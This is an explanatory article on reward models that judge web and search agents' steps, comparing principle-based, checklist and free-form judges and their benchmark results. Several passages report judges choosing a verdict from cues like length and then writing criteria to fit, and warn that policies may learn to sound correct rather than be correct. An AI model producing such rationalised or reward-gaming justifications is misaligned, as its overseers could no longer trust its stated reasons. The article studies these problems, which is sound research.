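# Written principles, checklists and free-form justifications in reward models that judge agent progress

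## What it means to judge an agent's progress, and three ways to write the reasons

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using software. It takes an action, such as clicking a link, filling in a form, running a search or calling another program, then reads the result and acts again. A reward model is a second model that scores or ranks the agent's actions. Developers use its output to train agents and to choose among possible actions while an agent is working. Many recent reward models are themselves language models that write an assessment before giving a score. Their designers disagree about what the assessment should contain. Some make the model state general principles first, some give it a checklist of sub-goals, and some let it explain its choice in ordinary prose. It is not obvious that the format matters much, since the same model could read the same web page in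 all three cases.

### Why single steps need judging

The simplest reward comes at the end of the task. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents that answer questions with a search engine. Their outcome reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. When an agent has run many searches, that single number doesn't show which one was useful. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

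Judging steps only by the outcome of the run also mislabels some of them. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs, on tasks ranging from multi-step questions to customer service. In the failed runs, between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps were correct, depending on the set of tasks. In the successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% were wrong. Training on outcomes alone would therefore discourage correct steps in failed runs and reinforce wrong steps in successful ones. The share of defensible steps in failed runs may be higher than these figures, because the labelling rule counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake.

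Agents also take some actions that they cannot undo. In mathematics, a model can write eight solutions and a judge can pick the best one, which uses only computing time. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, point out that this does not work for an agent that books flights, because nobody will refund the tickets from the failed attempts. The judge has to assess such an action before the agent takes it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agent actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact undo, those that the agent can only compensate for at some cost, and those that are permanent. Reading a page changes nothing, while sending an email is usually permanent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that an irreversible action early in a task also limits which corrections are possible later.

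Steps are hard to judge because a run can fail without any step being plainly wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists missing actions, insufficient evidence and unproductive exploration as causes of failure in agent tasks. So "progress" has to mean something other than "no errors". Fan and colleagues use three labels: +1 for a step that is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, such as opening a valid address that returns an error, and −1 for a step that is wrong or harmful. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WebArbiter*, instead ask which of two actions does more to complete the task. In their test set, the right answer is the action from a successful run with the fewest steps, so progress means following the shortest known route to success.

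### Reward models that write

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models by what they output. A scalar reward model outputs only a number. A semi-scalar one outputs a written critique and a number. A generative one outputs only text, and the score or preference is extracted from that text. Researchers often call a generative reward model a judge.

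A judge evaluates candidates by either pointwise scoring or pairwise preference. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives each candidate its own score, so it can assess a single action on its own. In pairwise preference, the judge picks the better of two candidates, so choosing among five takes several comparisons.

A process reward model (PRM) judges individual steps, while an outcome reward model judges only the final result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the output of a PRM as $q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t})$, the probability that step $z_t$ is correct given the task $x$ and the steps so far. According to the short history in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), researchers first built PRMs to check chains of reasoning, with step labels from human annotators or sampled continuations, and only later trained them for agents.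 The textbook warns that if a PRM rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Two judges can match on one of these distinctions and differ on another. Web-Shepherd, the checklist judge that Kim and colleagues built for web agents, and WebArbiter, the principle-based judge from Zhang and colleagues, are both generative PRMs, but Web-Shepherd gives pointwise scores while WebArbiter compares pairs. A comparison between the two therefore varies the scoring method as well as the kind of criteria.

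### Principles, checklists and narrative rationales

*Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a judge as a model that reads a situation and produces a pair $(r, v)$, where $r$ is a rationale in natural language and $v$ is a verdict for one of two candidates. The three formats differ in what $r$ must contain.

A principle is a general standard that the judge states and weighs before its verdict, for example "the action must refer to an element on the page". A checklist is a list of task-specific sub-goals or yes/no checks. The judge marks each item separately, and an aggregation rule, such as an average or "all must pass", combines the marks into one result. A narrative rationale is a free-form explanation of a verdict, with no criteria stated beforehand. "Rubric" means any written set of criteria, and papers use it for both principles and checklists.

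| | Principles | Checklist | Narrative rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | People, or the judge itself | People or a model, working from the task instruction | Nobody; the judge writes only its reasons |
| When? | Once for all tasks, or afresh at each step | Once per task, before the first step | No criteria beforehand; reasons appear at each step |
| How general are they? | They could apply to many tasks | They fit one task | The reasons fit one situation |
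| How do they become a verdict? | The judge weighs them, sometimes with percentages | A fixed rule combines the marks | The judge draws its conclusion in prose |

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that binary checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while free-text critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number. They write the reward for any rubric as $\sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the score of response $y$ to input $x$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. This formula doesn't apply to a narrative rationale, which has no list of $c_k$ to sum over.

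Real systems mix these categories. Under WebArbiter's prompt, the judge must write criteria for the case at hand and weight each one every time it compares two actions. In one published case the judge gave 40% of the weight to "Correctness & safety". In another it gave 60% to alignment with the task and 25% to correct element reference. These criteria look a lot like an improvised rubric, but they are still principles because their wording would fit other pages and tasks. Xu and colleagues fix a set of principles in advance, but at each step their judge turns the relevant ones into a rubric, awards points and divides by the maximum, so it scores principles as a checklist. A prompt in *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) likewise pairs principles with sub-verdicts, and the judge in *AdaPRA* (2026), which assesses data-science agents, receives its rubrics as input and can revise them. *Reinforcement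 Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the phrase "checklist-style rubric".

Shan and Shao treat principles and checklists as one kind of object, differing in how general they are. In their notation, a constitution, meaning a set of principles for every input, is a probability distribution $P(\mathcal{R})$ over possible criteria before anyone has seen the task. A task-specific rubric comes from $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$, the same distribution once the task $x$ is known. The aggregation rule is a separate component of their scheme, and the generality of the criteria does not determine it. Two judges with identical criteria can still disagree if one averages its marks and the other requires every item to pass.

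Narrative rationales also overlap with the other two forms, so "without criteria" in a results table often means "with fewer or vaguer criteria". The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reasons freely and at length before giving a verdict, but its prompt lists instruction fidelity, helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail as things to consider. The prompted models that Kim and colleagues test without a checklist still get a scale from 1 to 5 with a written description of each level. Web-Shepherd does use a checklist, but it writes a paragraph before marking any item.

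In any of these formats, the text before a verdict may not be the reason for it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge to write criteria, compare two responses under each criterion and then name a winner. When they continued the training with a reward only for naming the correct winner, the accuracy of the final choice rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. Their explanation is that the judge can pick a winner from cues such as length or style and then fill in the criteria to match. The test used preferences between ordinary model responses, so it does not show that judges of agents would change in the same way, but nothing in the explanation is specific to chat.

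### One choice in three formats

Zhang and colleagues give a small example of the kind of data they use. An agent has to find the 2026 submission page on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It has searched for "ICLR" and opened the homepage, which it sees as a text listing of page elements: a "Home" link, a heading "ICLR 2026", and buttons named "Select Year (2026)", "Dates", "Calls", "Guides" and "Organization". The two candidates for the next action are clicking "Call for Papers" and clicking "About", and the label marks "Call for Papers" as the better one. However, neither link appears in the listing, where the closest match is the "Calls" button.

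The three judgments that follow are constructions for illustration, and no system produced them. A judge that works from principles might write:

> Under valid reference (40%), an action must name an element that exists on the page. Under task progress (60%), an action should bring the agent nearer to its goal. The page lists neither "Call for Papers" nor "About", but "Calls" is a near match for "Call for Papers", and nothing resembles "About". Conferences put submission instructions in their call for papers, so "Call for Papers" is also stronger on progress and is the better action.

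A checklist judge would start from a list that existed before the agent opened the site:

The checklist has three items: (1) reach the official ICLR website, (2) open the 2026 edition, and (3) open the submission page. "Call for Papers" and "About" are both marked Yes on the first two items. On the third, "Call for Papers" is marked In Progress and "About" is marked No.

With one point for "Yes" and half a point for "In Progress", the weighting in Web-Shepherd, the averages are 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83 and 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The whole difference comes from item 3. A narrative judge might write:

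> The agent is on the ICLR 2026 homepage and needs the submission page. A call for papers explains how to submit, so clicking that link should lead straight there. An "About" page usually offers background, so "Call for Papers" is the better action.

All three prefer the same action, but only the text with principles mentions the missing link. The checklist has no item for it, because its writer could not have known what the page would look like. The narrative omits it, though a more careful narrative could have included it. If a test later found that the judge with principles caught more invalid clicks, the cause might be the format, or just that somebody had thought to mention page elements.

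### Two measures of accuracy

To test a judge, Zhang and colleagues built WebPRMBench, a set of 1,150 situations from web tasks, each with one correct action and four rejected ones. Pairwise accuracy is the share of two-way comparisons in which the judge prefers the correct action. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of situations in which the correct action beats every distractor. For situation $i$, with correct action $a_i^{+}$ and distractors $a_i^{-1}, \dots, a_i^{-4}$, the score is

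$$\prod_{q=1}^{4} \mathbb{1}\left[a_i^{+} \succ a_i^{-q}\right],$$

which is 1 only if the judge gets all four comparisons right.

Best-of-N is much stricter than the pairwise measure because the judge must get all four comparisons right. If a judge were right in 89% of comparisons and the four comparisons were independent, it would get all four right with probability $0.89^4 \approx 0.63$. A judge that guessed at random would score 50% on the pairwise measure and about 6% on best-of-N.

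Real comparisons are not independent. The 7-billion-parameter version of WebArbiter averages 89.19% pairwise and 74.60% best-of-N, well above the 63% expected if comparisons were independent, so its mistakes must cluster, with several on a confusing page and none on others. With four distractors, a judge with 89% pairwise accuracy can have a best-of-N accuracy anywhere from 56%, if every mistake falls in a different situation, to 89%, if the mistakes come four to a situation. The gap between two models can also depend on the measure. As prompted judges on the same test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 score 82.64% and 82.13% on pairwise accuracy, but 56.92% and 65.50% on best-of-N. Best-of-N is closer to what the judge has to do when an agent proposes several actions and executes the one the judge prefers.

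### Three questions inside one

Asking which format tracks progress best runs together questions that need different experiments.

Do explicit criteria improve accuracy at all? A fair test holds the model and the training data constant and adds or removes the criteria.

Do written criteria help out of domain, on websites or kinds of task absent from the judge's training data? A judge may do very well on familiar sites, with or without stated criteria, because it has learned what the right click tends to look like there. Criteria could therefore add almost nothing on familiar sites and still be valuable on unfamiliar ones, so an average over both can hide the effect.

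Testing whether format alone matters requires writing the same standards as principles, as checklist items and as prose. In the ICLR case, all three texts would have to mention the missing link. A win for WebArbiter over Web-Shepherd cannot show whether format matters, because the two judges also differ in what their criteria cover and in how they score.

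## How each kind of judge turns text into a reward

Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter were trained on the same set of web tasks, but Web-Shepherd gives each action a number based on the probabilities of its checklist marks, while WebArbiter writes weighted criteria and then chooses between two actions. Two other methods use principles to produce numbers. Xu and colleagues built Principle Process Reward (PPR) to train search agents, and Liu and colleagues at the AI company DeepSeek developed Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT) to judge ordinary model responses.

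### The WebPRM Collection

When Kim and colleagues started work on Web-Shepherd, nobody had published a training set for judges of single web actions, so they made one. They chose 50 websites from Mind2Web, an existing collection of web tasks, excluding sites that block automated browsers. Annotators wrote 20 tasks for each site, performed them in a recording tool, and wrote a program to check whether each task had succeeded. Project managers discarded 15% of the work, leaving 851 tasks. The median run takes about 5 steps for easy tasks, 9 for medium and 20 for hard.

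The annotators' own actions count as correct. To get wrong actions, Kim and colleagues sampled alternatives from several language models at the same step and applied rules to remove any that might also work. For example, an agent can type into a search box directly or click on it first, so the rules treat neither as a mistake, but they do count a click on an unrelated element as one. The researchers acknowledge that these rules cannot guarantee that every label is correct.

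The collection contains 9,473 chosen actions and 30,960 rejected ones. Kim and colleagues describe it as 40,000 preference pairs, which is about the total number of actions. Pairing each rejected action with the chosen action for its step gives about 31,000 pairs, close to the 30,000 that Zhang and colleagues report using for WebArbiter.

For each of the 851 tasks, GPT-4o received the instruction and the annotator's run, wrote a short analysis of the sub-goals, and then wrote the checklist. That was too few checklists for training, so the researchers had GPT-4o write more for 1,000 Mind2Web instructions and for new instructions it generated itself, bringing the total to about 3,600. The items are deliberately coarse. If a task needs two search filters, the checklist has one item for filtering, so an agent can apply the filters in either order without losing marks.

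### Web-Shepherd: averaging the marks

Before the agent's first step, Web-Shepherd reads the instruction and the starting address and writes a checklist, usually with three or four items for an easy task and four or five for a harder one. Then, at each step, it reads the checklist, the agent's earlier actions, the text listing of the current page, and the proposed action with the agent's stated reason for it. Some versions also read a screenshot.

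The judge first writes a narrative rationale, a paragraph of feedback on the proposed action, and then marks each checklist item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". An item that the agent completed earlier still gets a "Yes", so the marks reflect progress on the whole task.

Kim and colleagues train the judge by next-token prediction, the usual way to train a language model. If $F$ is the feedback, $J$ the marks and $y = [F; J]$ the two joined together, the training loss is

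$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C, o, a),$$

where $C$ is the checklist, $o$ is the page and $a$ is the proposed action. Minimising this loss teaches the model to reproduce the feedback and marks in the training data. The models are small, with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

To get a score, Web-Shepherd does not use the mark that it prints. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the scoring rule uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "In Progress" at the point where the mark appears. Near-synonyms count too, so "Done" adds to "Yes" and "Partial" adds to "In Progress". For a checklist with $L$ items, the reward is

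$$r(o, a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big].$$

The judge writes five assessments of each action and averages their scores.

Suppose the task is to find the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Denver on a given date. The agent has searched for flights and can now click either a "Nonstop" filter or a "Hotels" tab. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

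| Checklist item | "Nonstop": P(Yes), P(In Progress) | Item score | "Hotels": P(Yes), P(In Progress) | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the flight search | 0.98, 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.98, 0.01 | 0.985 |
| 2. Search the route and date | 0.90, 0.08 | 0.940 | 0.90, 0.08 | 0.940 |
| 3. Show only non-stop flights | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.02, 0.06 | 0.050 |
| 4. Open the cheapest result | 0.02, 0.16 | 0.100 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.020 |
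| **Average** | | **0.66** | | **0.50** |

"Nonstop" wins by 0.16. Most of its score comes from items 1 and 2, which the agent had finished before this step. This doesn't affect the ranking when the judge compares actions for the same step, because every candidate gets the same credit for past work. But if a developer used the raw score to train an agent, the agent would be rewarded again at every later step for having opened the flight search. Kim and colleagues leave such training to future work.

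The formula also has no negative marks. Neither signing the user up for a newsletter nor scrolling down the page completes any item on this checklist. The sign-up can score lower than scrolling only if the judge gives it lower marks on the four items, which have nothing to do with newsletters.

Judges choose the correct action much more often when they are scored with probabilities instead of printed marks. With printed marks and four items, a score can take only nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, so competing actions often tie. Kim and colleagues tested several scoring rules on the 8-billion-parameter judge. Printed marks from a single assessment put the correct action first in 67.4% of steps, compared with 79.2% for probabilities from a single assessment and 86.1% for probabilities averaged over five assessments. The judge and the checklists were the same each time, so the scoring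 rule alone accounts for the gain of almost 19 points. Any comparison between a checklist judge and another judge has to account for the scoring rule.

### WebArbiter: a verdict between two actions

WebArbiter also reads the page as text, along with the instruction, the earlier actions and the web addresses. It has no checklist, and it reads two proposed actions at once, each with the agent's reason for it. Its output has four blocks:

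- **State** describes the current page and what the agent has done so far.
- **Criteria** lists principles for this decision, with a weight for each.
- **Analysis** compares the two actions under those principles.
- **Answer** names the better action and contains nothing else.

The narrative parts are State and Analysis. The judge describes the page before it writes any criteria, so the criteria can draw on that description. In the ICLR example, the judge can detect the missing link and then write a principle about valid page elements.

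The judge writes weights such as "40%" as text, and no program multiplies or adds them. The reward depends only on the Answer block, so the judge could give task progress most of the weight and still choose the action that its own analysis rates lower on progress.

WebArbiter is trained in two stages. In the first, it learns to reproduce justifications written by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for about 10,000 pairs of actions from the WebPRM Collection. Each justification derives principles from the task and page, compares the two actions and ends with the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues added this distillation stage because prompted models often gave shallow and inconsistent reasons. They also expected WebArbiter to pick up o3's biases, so the second stage uses reinforcement learning on the remaining 20,000 or so pairs, in which the model writes its own judgments and gets a reward for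 each.

The reinforcement learning method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same input. For each pair of actions, the 7-billion-parameter WebArbiter writes seven judgments. A judgment earns $+1$ if its verdict matches the label and $-1$ if it doesn't. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

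and makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If five of the seven verdicts are right, the mean reward is $3/7 \approx 0.43$ and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each correct judgment then gets an advantage of about $+0.63$, and each wrong one gets about $-1.58$. If all seven verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the pair teaches the model nothing.

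**The reward in this stage depends on the verdict, not on the quality of the principles.** A judgment earns $+1$ for a correct verdict and $-1$ for a wrong one, however relevant or sensible its criteria are. With only two possible answers, a judgment with useless criteria will be right about half the time by luck. Good principles can still become more common if they lead to correct verdicts more often. However, the reward does not stop the judge from choosing an answer first and then writing principles to fit, which is how Chen and colleagues explained their chat results.

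The full training objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, \hat{y})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward for verdict $\hat{y}$ on input $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after distillation. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the distilled model, and it is the only term that acts on the wording of the principles. It keeps them similar to what o3 would write, whether or not they are good.

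### Choosing among five actions

In reward-guided search, the agent proposes five actions at each step. Web-Shepherd scores all five, and the agent executes the one with the highest score. WebArbiter can only compare two actions at a time, so Zhang and colleagues use a knockout tournament, a method from *Reward Reasoning Model*. The judge compares two actions, drops the loser and sends the winner on to another comparison until one action is left.

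Each comparison removes one action, so five candidates always need four comparisons. Comparing every pair would take ten. In one possible bracket, A meets B and C meets D, the two winners meet, and the winner of that match meets E.

The correct action can win the tournament without beating all four others, because some of them lose to each other first. Suppose again that the judge is right in 89% of independent comparisons. In the bracket above, a correct action in E's place plays one match and wins the tournament with probability 0.89. In any other place it has to win three matches, with probability $0.89^3 \approx 0.70$. The average over the five places is about 0.74, compared with 0.63 for best-of-N accuracy, so best-of-N is a harsher test than the tournament.

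If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner of the tournament depends on which actions are paired first. A tournament also produces a winner even when all five actions are bad, and WebArbiter's verdicts don't show when this has happened. Web-Shepherd could give all five low scores, and a developer could set the agent to stop or try again when no score is high enough.

### PPR: points for each step, adjusted by the outcome

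Xu and colleagues use their judge to train a search agent, so each step needs its own score. In each turn, the agent writes reasoning and a search query, then receives documents. The judge receives the question, all earlier turns and the whole current turn, including the returned documents. It can therefore assess the search by its results, while Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter have to predict the effect of an action before the agent takes it. Having the results makes the step easier to judge, but the judgment comes too late to prevent a bad action.

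In the design, the judge has a library of principles $\mathcal{P}$, such as formatting, correctness and relevance, and picks a relevant subset $\mathcal{P}_t$ for each turn $t$. The actual prompt is looser. It says the most important principles are whether the agent extracted the right information from the documents, whether it wrote a good query, and whether it was right to search or not. It also tells the judge to "generate reasonable principles", so the judge can add its own. A separate rule sets the score to zero if any text falls outside the required format.

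The judge's output has two lines. The first is a prose analysis, which is where the narrative rationale appears, and the second gives the points earned and the points available. The process score is the ratio of the two:

$$\hat{r}_{p,t} = \frac{\sum_{p_i \in \mathcal{P}_t} \text{score}(p_i)}{\sum_{p_i \in \mathcal{P}_t} \text{max score}(p_i)}.$$

In one published run, the agent had to name a former co-driver of the Finnish head of a Toyota rally team. Its first search found the team's head and scored 4 of 6, and its second found the co-driver and scored 6 of 6. In another run, the agent searched for the literal word "query", got a page about Quaker spiritual practice, and scored 1 of 6.

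The prompt requires a separate score on each principle, but the published analyses contain only general comments and a total, so a reader cannot tell on which principle the Toyota search lost its two points. The choice of principles also affects the ratio. If a step earns 9 of 15 points, including 0 of 5 on one principle, the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.9 when the judge leaves that principle out.

The process score is not yet the reward. Xu and colleagues found that training became unstable when they simply combined process scores with outcome rewards, so they adjust each step's score with a rule called ReNorm. It starts by subtracting the average from each part:

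$$r = (\hat{r}_p - \mu) + (r_o - \pi),$$

where $r_o$ is the outcome reward of 1 or 0, $\mu$ is the average process score and $\pi$ is the average outcome. They assume that both averages are about one half, which gives the rule they use in practice:

$$r_{p,t} = \hat{r}_{p,t} + r_o - 1.$$

A step with 9 of 15 points has a process score of 0.6. The step's reward is $0.6 + 1 - 1 = +0.6$ if the final answer is right and $0.6 + 0 - 1 = -0.4$ if it is wrong. The assumption about the averages is rough. In the runs that Xu and colleagues labelled for their own benchmark, the average step score was 0.652.

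ReNorm lets the judge's score change the size of a step's reward, but no step in a failed run can get a positive reward and no step in a successful run can get a negative one. This stops an agent from earning rewards for tidy searches that lead to a wrong answer, but it also brings back some of the mislabelling that step-level judges are meant to fix. A perfect step in a failed run gets $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, so the agent isn't encouraged to repeat it. The search for the word "query" came from a run with a correct final answer, so it gets $1/6 + 1 - 1 \approx +0.17$.

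The last token (a word or part of a word) of each turn gets that turn's reward. The last token of the whole run gets the plain outcome reward, and all other tokens get zero. The rewards add up over the run, so an extra search in a successful run adds reward only if the judge gives it points. In another of the published examples, the agent repeated a failed search word for word and scored 0 of 6, so that step would have received no reward even if the final answer had been right.

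Xu and colleagues made the judge by training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 2,000 runs. Two larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored each step. The researchers discarded cases where the two scores differed by more than 0.4 and reviewed smaller disagreements by hand. The judge learned only by imitating these examples, without reinforcement learning, so agreement between the two larger models largely defines what counts as a good step.

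### SPCT: many judgments and a vote

SPCT came out in April 2025, before PPR and WebArbiter, and it treats principles as part of the judgment. Earlier systems often relied on a fixed list that people had written. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues found that principles helped much more when the researchers kept only those that had led to correct scores, so they decided to train the judge to write better ones. If $x$ is the user's request and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the responses, the judge first writes principles and then a critique based on them:

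$$\{p_i\} \sim p_\theta(x, \{y_i\}), \qquad C \sim r_\theta(x, \{y_i\}, \{p_i\}).$$

The same model does both. The narrative rationale appears in the critique $C$, between the principles and the scores. Scoring is pointwise, and each response gets a whole number from 1 to 10.

The DeepSeek prompt supplies four general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and asks for "other potential criteria specific to the query and the context", with weights. WebArbiter's prompt uses the same phrase for its Criteria block, including the word "other", but lists no general criteria before it. Zhang and colleagues seem to have adapted the DeepSeek prompt and removed the general criteria, so WebArbiter has to write all of its own.

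The first training stage is rejective fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues have an existing model judge each example three times and discard judgments that favour the wrong response. They also drop examples that the model gets right all three times, which are too easy to teach it much. For some examples, they tell the model which response is best before it writes the judgment. They noticed that these hinted judgments sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks, which is evidence that a model can write a critique to fit a verdict it already has.

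The second stage also uses GRPO. A judgment earns $+1$ if the best response gets a strictly higher score than all the others, and $-1$ otherwise. For a single response, the score has to match the correct label. As in WebArbiter, the reward depends only on the result. Liu and colleagues used a much stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, with $\beta = 0.08$ compared with 0.001 in WebArbiter. When they made this penalty too small, the judge's performance collapsed on some kinds of test question.

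When the trained judge is in use, it can write many judgments of the same responses, each with its own principles, and add up the scores. With $k$ judgments, the total for response $i$ is

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

Adding the scores from eight judgments makes the scale finer, because two responses that tie in one judgment may not tie in the total. It also makes the result less dependent on any one set of principles. The researchers shuffle the responses before each judgment so that their order doesn't favour any of them.

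Some judgments will be poor, so Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model to filter them out. This meta reward model scores each judgment by how likely it is to be correct. By default, only the higher-scoring half of the judgments are counted in the vote.

A published case on a programming task shows how this works. The judge compared two pieces of code for computing a sequence of numbers, and the second was better. It wrote three judgments:

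| Judgment | Score for code 1 | Score for code 2 | Meta reward model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.78 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.31 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.67 |
| **Total** | **20** | **27** | |

The first judgment found a similar mistake in both pieces of code and gave them equal scores. The other two judgments found a mistake only in the first piece. The meta reward model gave the first judgment by far the lowest rating, and without that judgment the totals would be 12 and 19.

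The meta reward model is the only part of the four designs that rates a finished judgment as a whole, including its principles. But its training labels depend on whether the judgment's scores picked the right response, so here too a judgment with bad principles counts as a good example if it happens to pick correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that their judge could also assess single steps, though they did little to test this.

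### The four designs side by side

| | Web-Shepherd | WebArbiter | PPR | SPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One proposed web action | Two proposed web actions | One completed search turn | One or more model responses |
| Criteria | Usually 3 to 5 sub-goals, written once per task | Weighted principles, written for each comparison | Principles from a library, plus any the judge adds | Four general criteria, plus weighted principles for each request |
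| Where the prose is | Feedback before the marks | State and Analysis blocks | Analysis before the points | Critique before the scores |
| How the judge learns | Imitates feedback and marks | Imitates o3, then gets ±1 for the verdict | Imitates scored examples | Imitates filtered judgments, then gets ±1 for the result |
| What comes out | Average of item probabilities, from 0 to 1 | The preferred action | Share of points + outcome − 1, from −1 to 1 | Scores from 1 to 10, added over many judgments |

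## Comparisons of complete judges on the same test

On WebPRMBench, the 7-billion-parameter WebArbiter averages 74.60% on best-of-N accuracy, 31 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd at 43.28%. GPT-5, which Zhang and colleagues prompted to choose the better of two actions, scores 65.50%. Zhang and colleagues attribute WebArbiter's lead to its principles and describe checklists as fragile. But WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd differ in so many other ways that their scores are weak evidence about principles or checklists.

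### What the test contains

The 1,150 steps in WebPRMBench come from four environments. Mind2Web supplies 707, on consumer sites such as airlines and shops. WebArena supplies 201, on working copies of sites that include a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. Another 212 come from WorkArena, where agents use ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage IT and personnel. The last 30 come from AssistantBench, where agents work on the open web.

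Zhang and colleagues took the correct actions from AgentRewardBench, a collection of more than a thousand agent runs that experts have labeled as successful or not. They used the shortest successful runs, and annotators cut any remaining detours. To get the wrong actions, they prompted models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT, Claude and Gemini families for an action at the same step. They used rules to remove alternatives that might also work, and reviewers then discarded any that still looked valid. Most actions in both groups are clicks or typing, so a judge can't do well just by preferring one type of action.

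This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves only wrong actions that are clearly invalid or useless. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a judge can tell a good action from a slightly better one.

The Mind2Web part of the test by Zhang and colleagues seems to be older than the rest. They describe their test as an expansion of WebRewardBench, which Kim and colleagues built for Web-Shepherd with 707 steps from Mind2Web and 69 from WebArena. Both tests have the same number of Mind2Web steps.

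### Most of the lead over GPT-5 comes from familiar sites

Both trained judges learned only from Mind2Web sites, so the table's last column excludes Mind2Web. All figures are best-of-N accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average of four | Average without Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 39.18 | 42.79 | 53.33 | 35.85 | 42.78 | 43.99 |
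| GPT-5, prompted | 62.39 | 71.64 | 63.33 | 64.62 | 65.50 | 66.53 |
| Web-Shepherd-3B | 65.21 | 41.29 | 46.67 | 21.23 | 43.60 | 36.40 |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 73.69 | 43.88 | 30.00 | 25.53 | 43.28 | 33.14 |
| WebArbiter-3B | 78.42 | 56.22 | 46.67 | 54.81 | 59.06 | 52.57 |
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.53 | 68.66 | 70.00 | 70.19 | 74.60 | 69.62 |
| WebArbiter-8B | 94.09 | 67.16 | 80.00 | 65.38 | 76.66 | 70.85 |

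WebArbiter-7B leads GPT-5 by 9.1 points when scores are averaged over the test's four parts. Without Mind2Web, the lead falls to 3.1 points, and GPT-5 is ahead on WebArena. The 30 steps from AssistantBench also count as much in the average as the 707 from Mind2Web. On AssistantBench, WebArbiter-7B judges 21 steps correctly and GPT-5 judges 19, a difference of almost 7 points.

In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer prompted models on the three environments outside Mind2Web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 65.88% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.71%. The 7-billion-parameter judge is roughly level with these models on unfamiliar sites, which is impressive for its size.

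The pattern is reversed when WebArbiter-7B is compared with Web-Shepherd-8B, which it leads by 16 points on Mind2Web and by 36 on the other three environments. This pattern would appear if principles carried over to new sites better than checklists do, but several other differences between the judges would also produce it.

### The judges differ in more than their criteria

A judge that writes no reasons also beats Web-Shepherd. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection to output only the name of the better action. This answer-only judge averages 55.80%, more than 12 points above Web-Shepherd-8B, so a judge can achieve about 40% of WebArbiter's 31-point lead without writing any principles.

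Only WebArbiter was trained with reinforcement learning, which probably accounts for another large part of the gap, since WebArbiter averaged 60.25% after distillation alone. The teachers also differ, as WebArbiter's justifications came from o3 and Web-Shepherd's checklists came from GPT-4o. Nobody has published a checklist judge distilled from o3 and then trained with the same reinforcement learning.

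The choice of base model is easier to rule out as the cause of WebArbiter's lead. WebArbiter-7B and Web-Shepherd-8B start from different models, but the 3-billion-parameter versions both start from Qwen2.5-3B, and there WebArbiter leads by 15 points. The 8-billion-parameter versions both start from Qwen3-8B, and there it leads by 33.

WebPRMBench also tests judges on pairs of actions, which matches WebArbiter's training but not Web-Shepherd's. This may put Web-Shepherd at a disadvantage, although training on comparisons does not help by itself. Kim and colleagues retrained Web-Shepherd-3B with the Bradley-Terry loss, a standard method that trains a judge to score the correct action above the rejected one. The retrained judge did worse, especially on WebArena.

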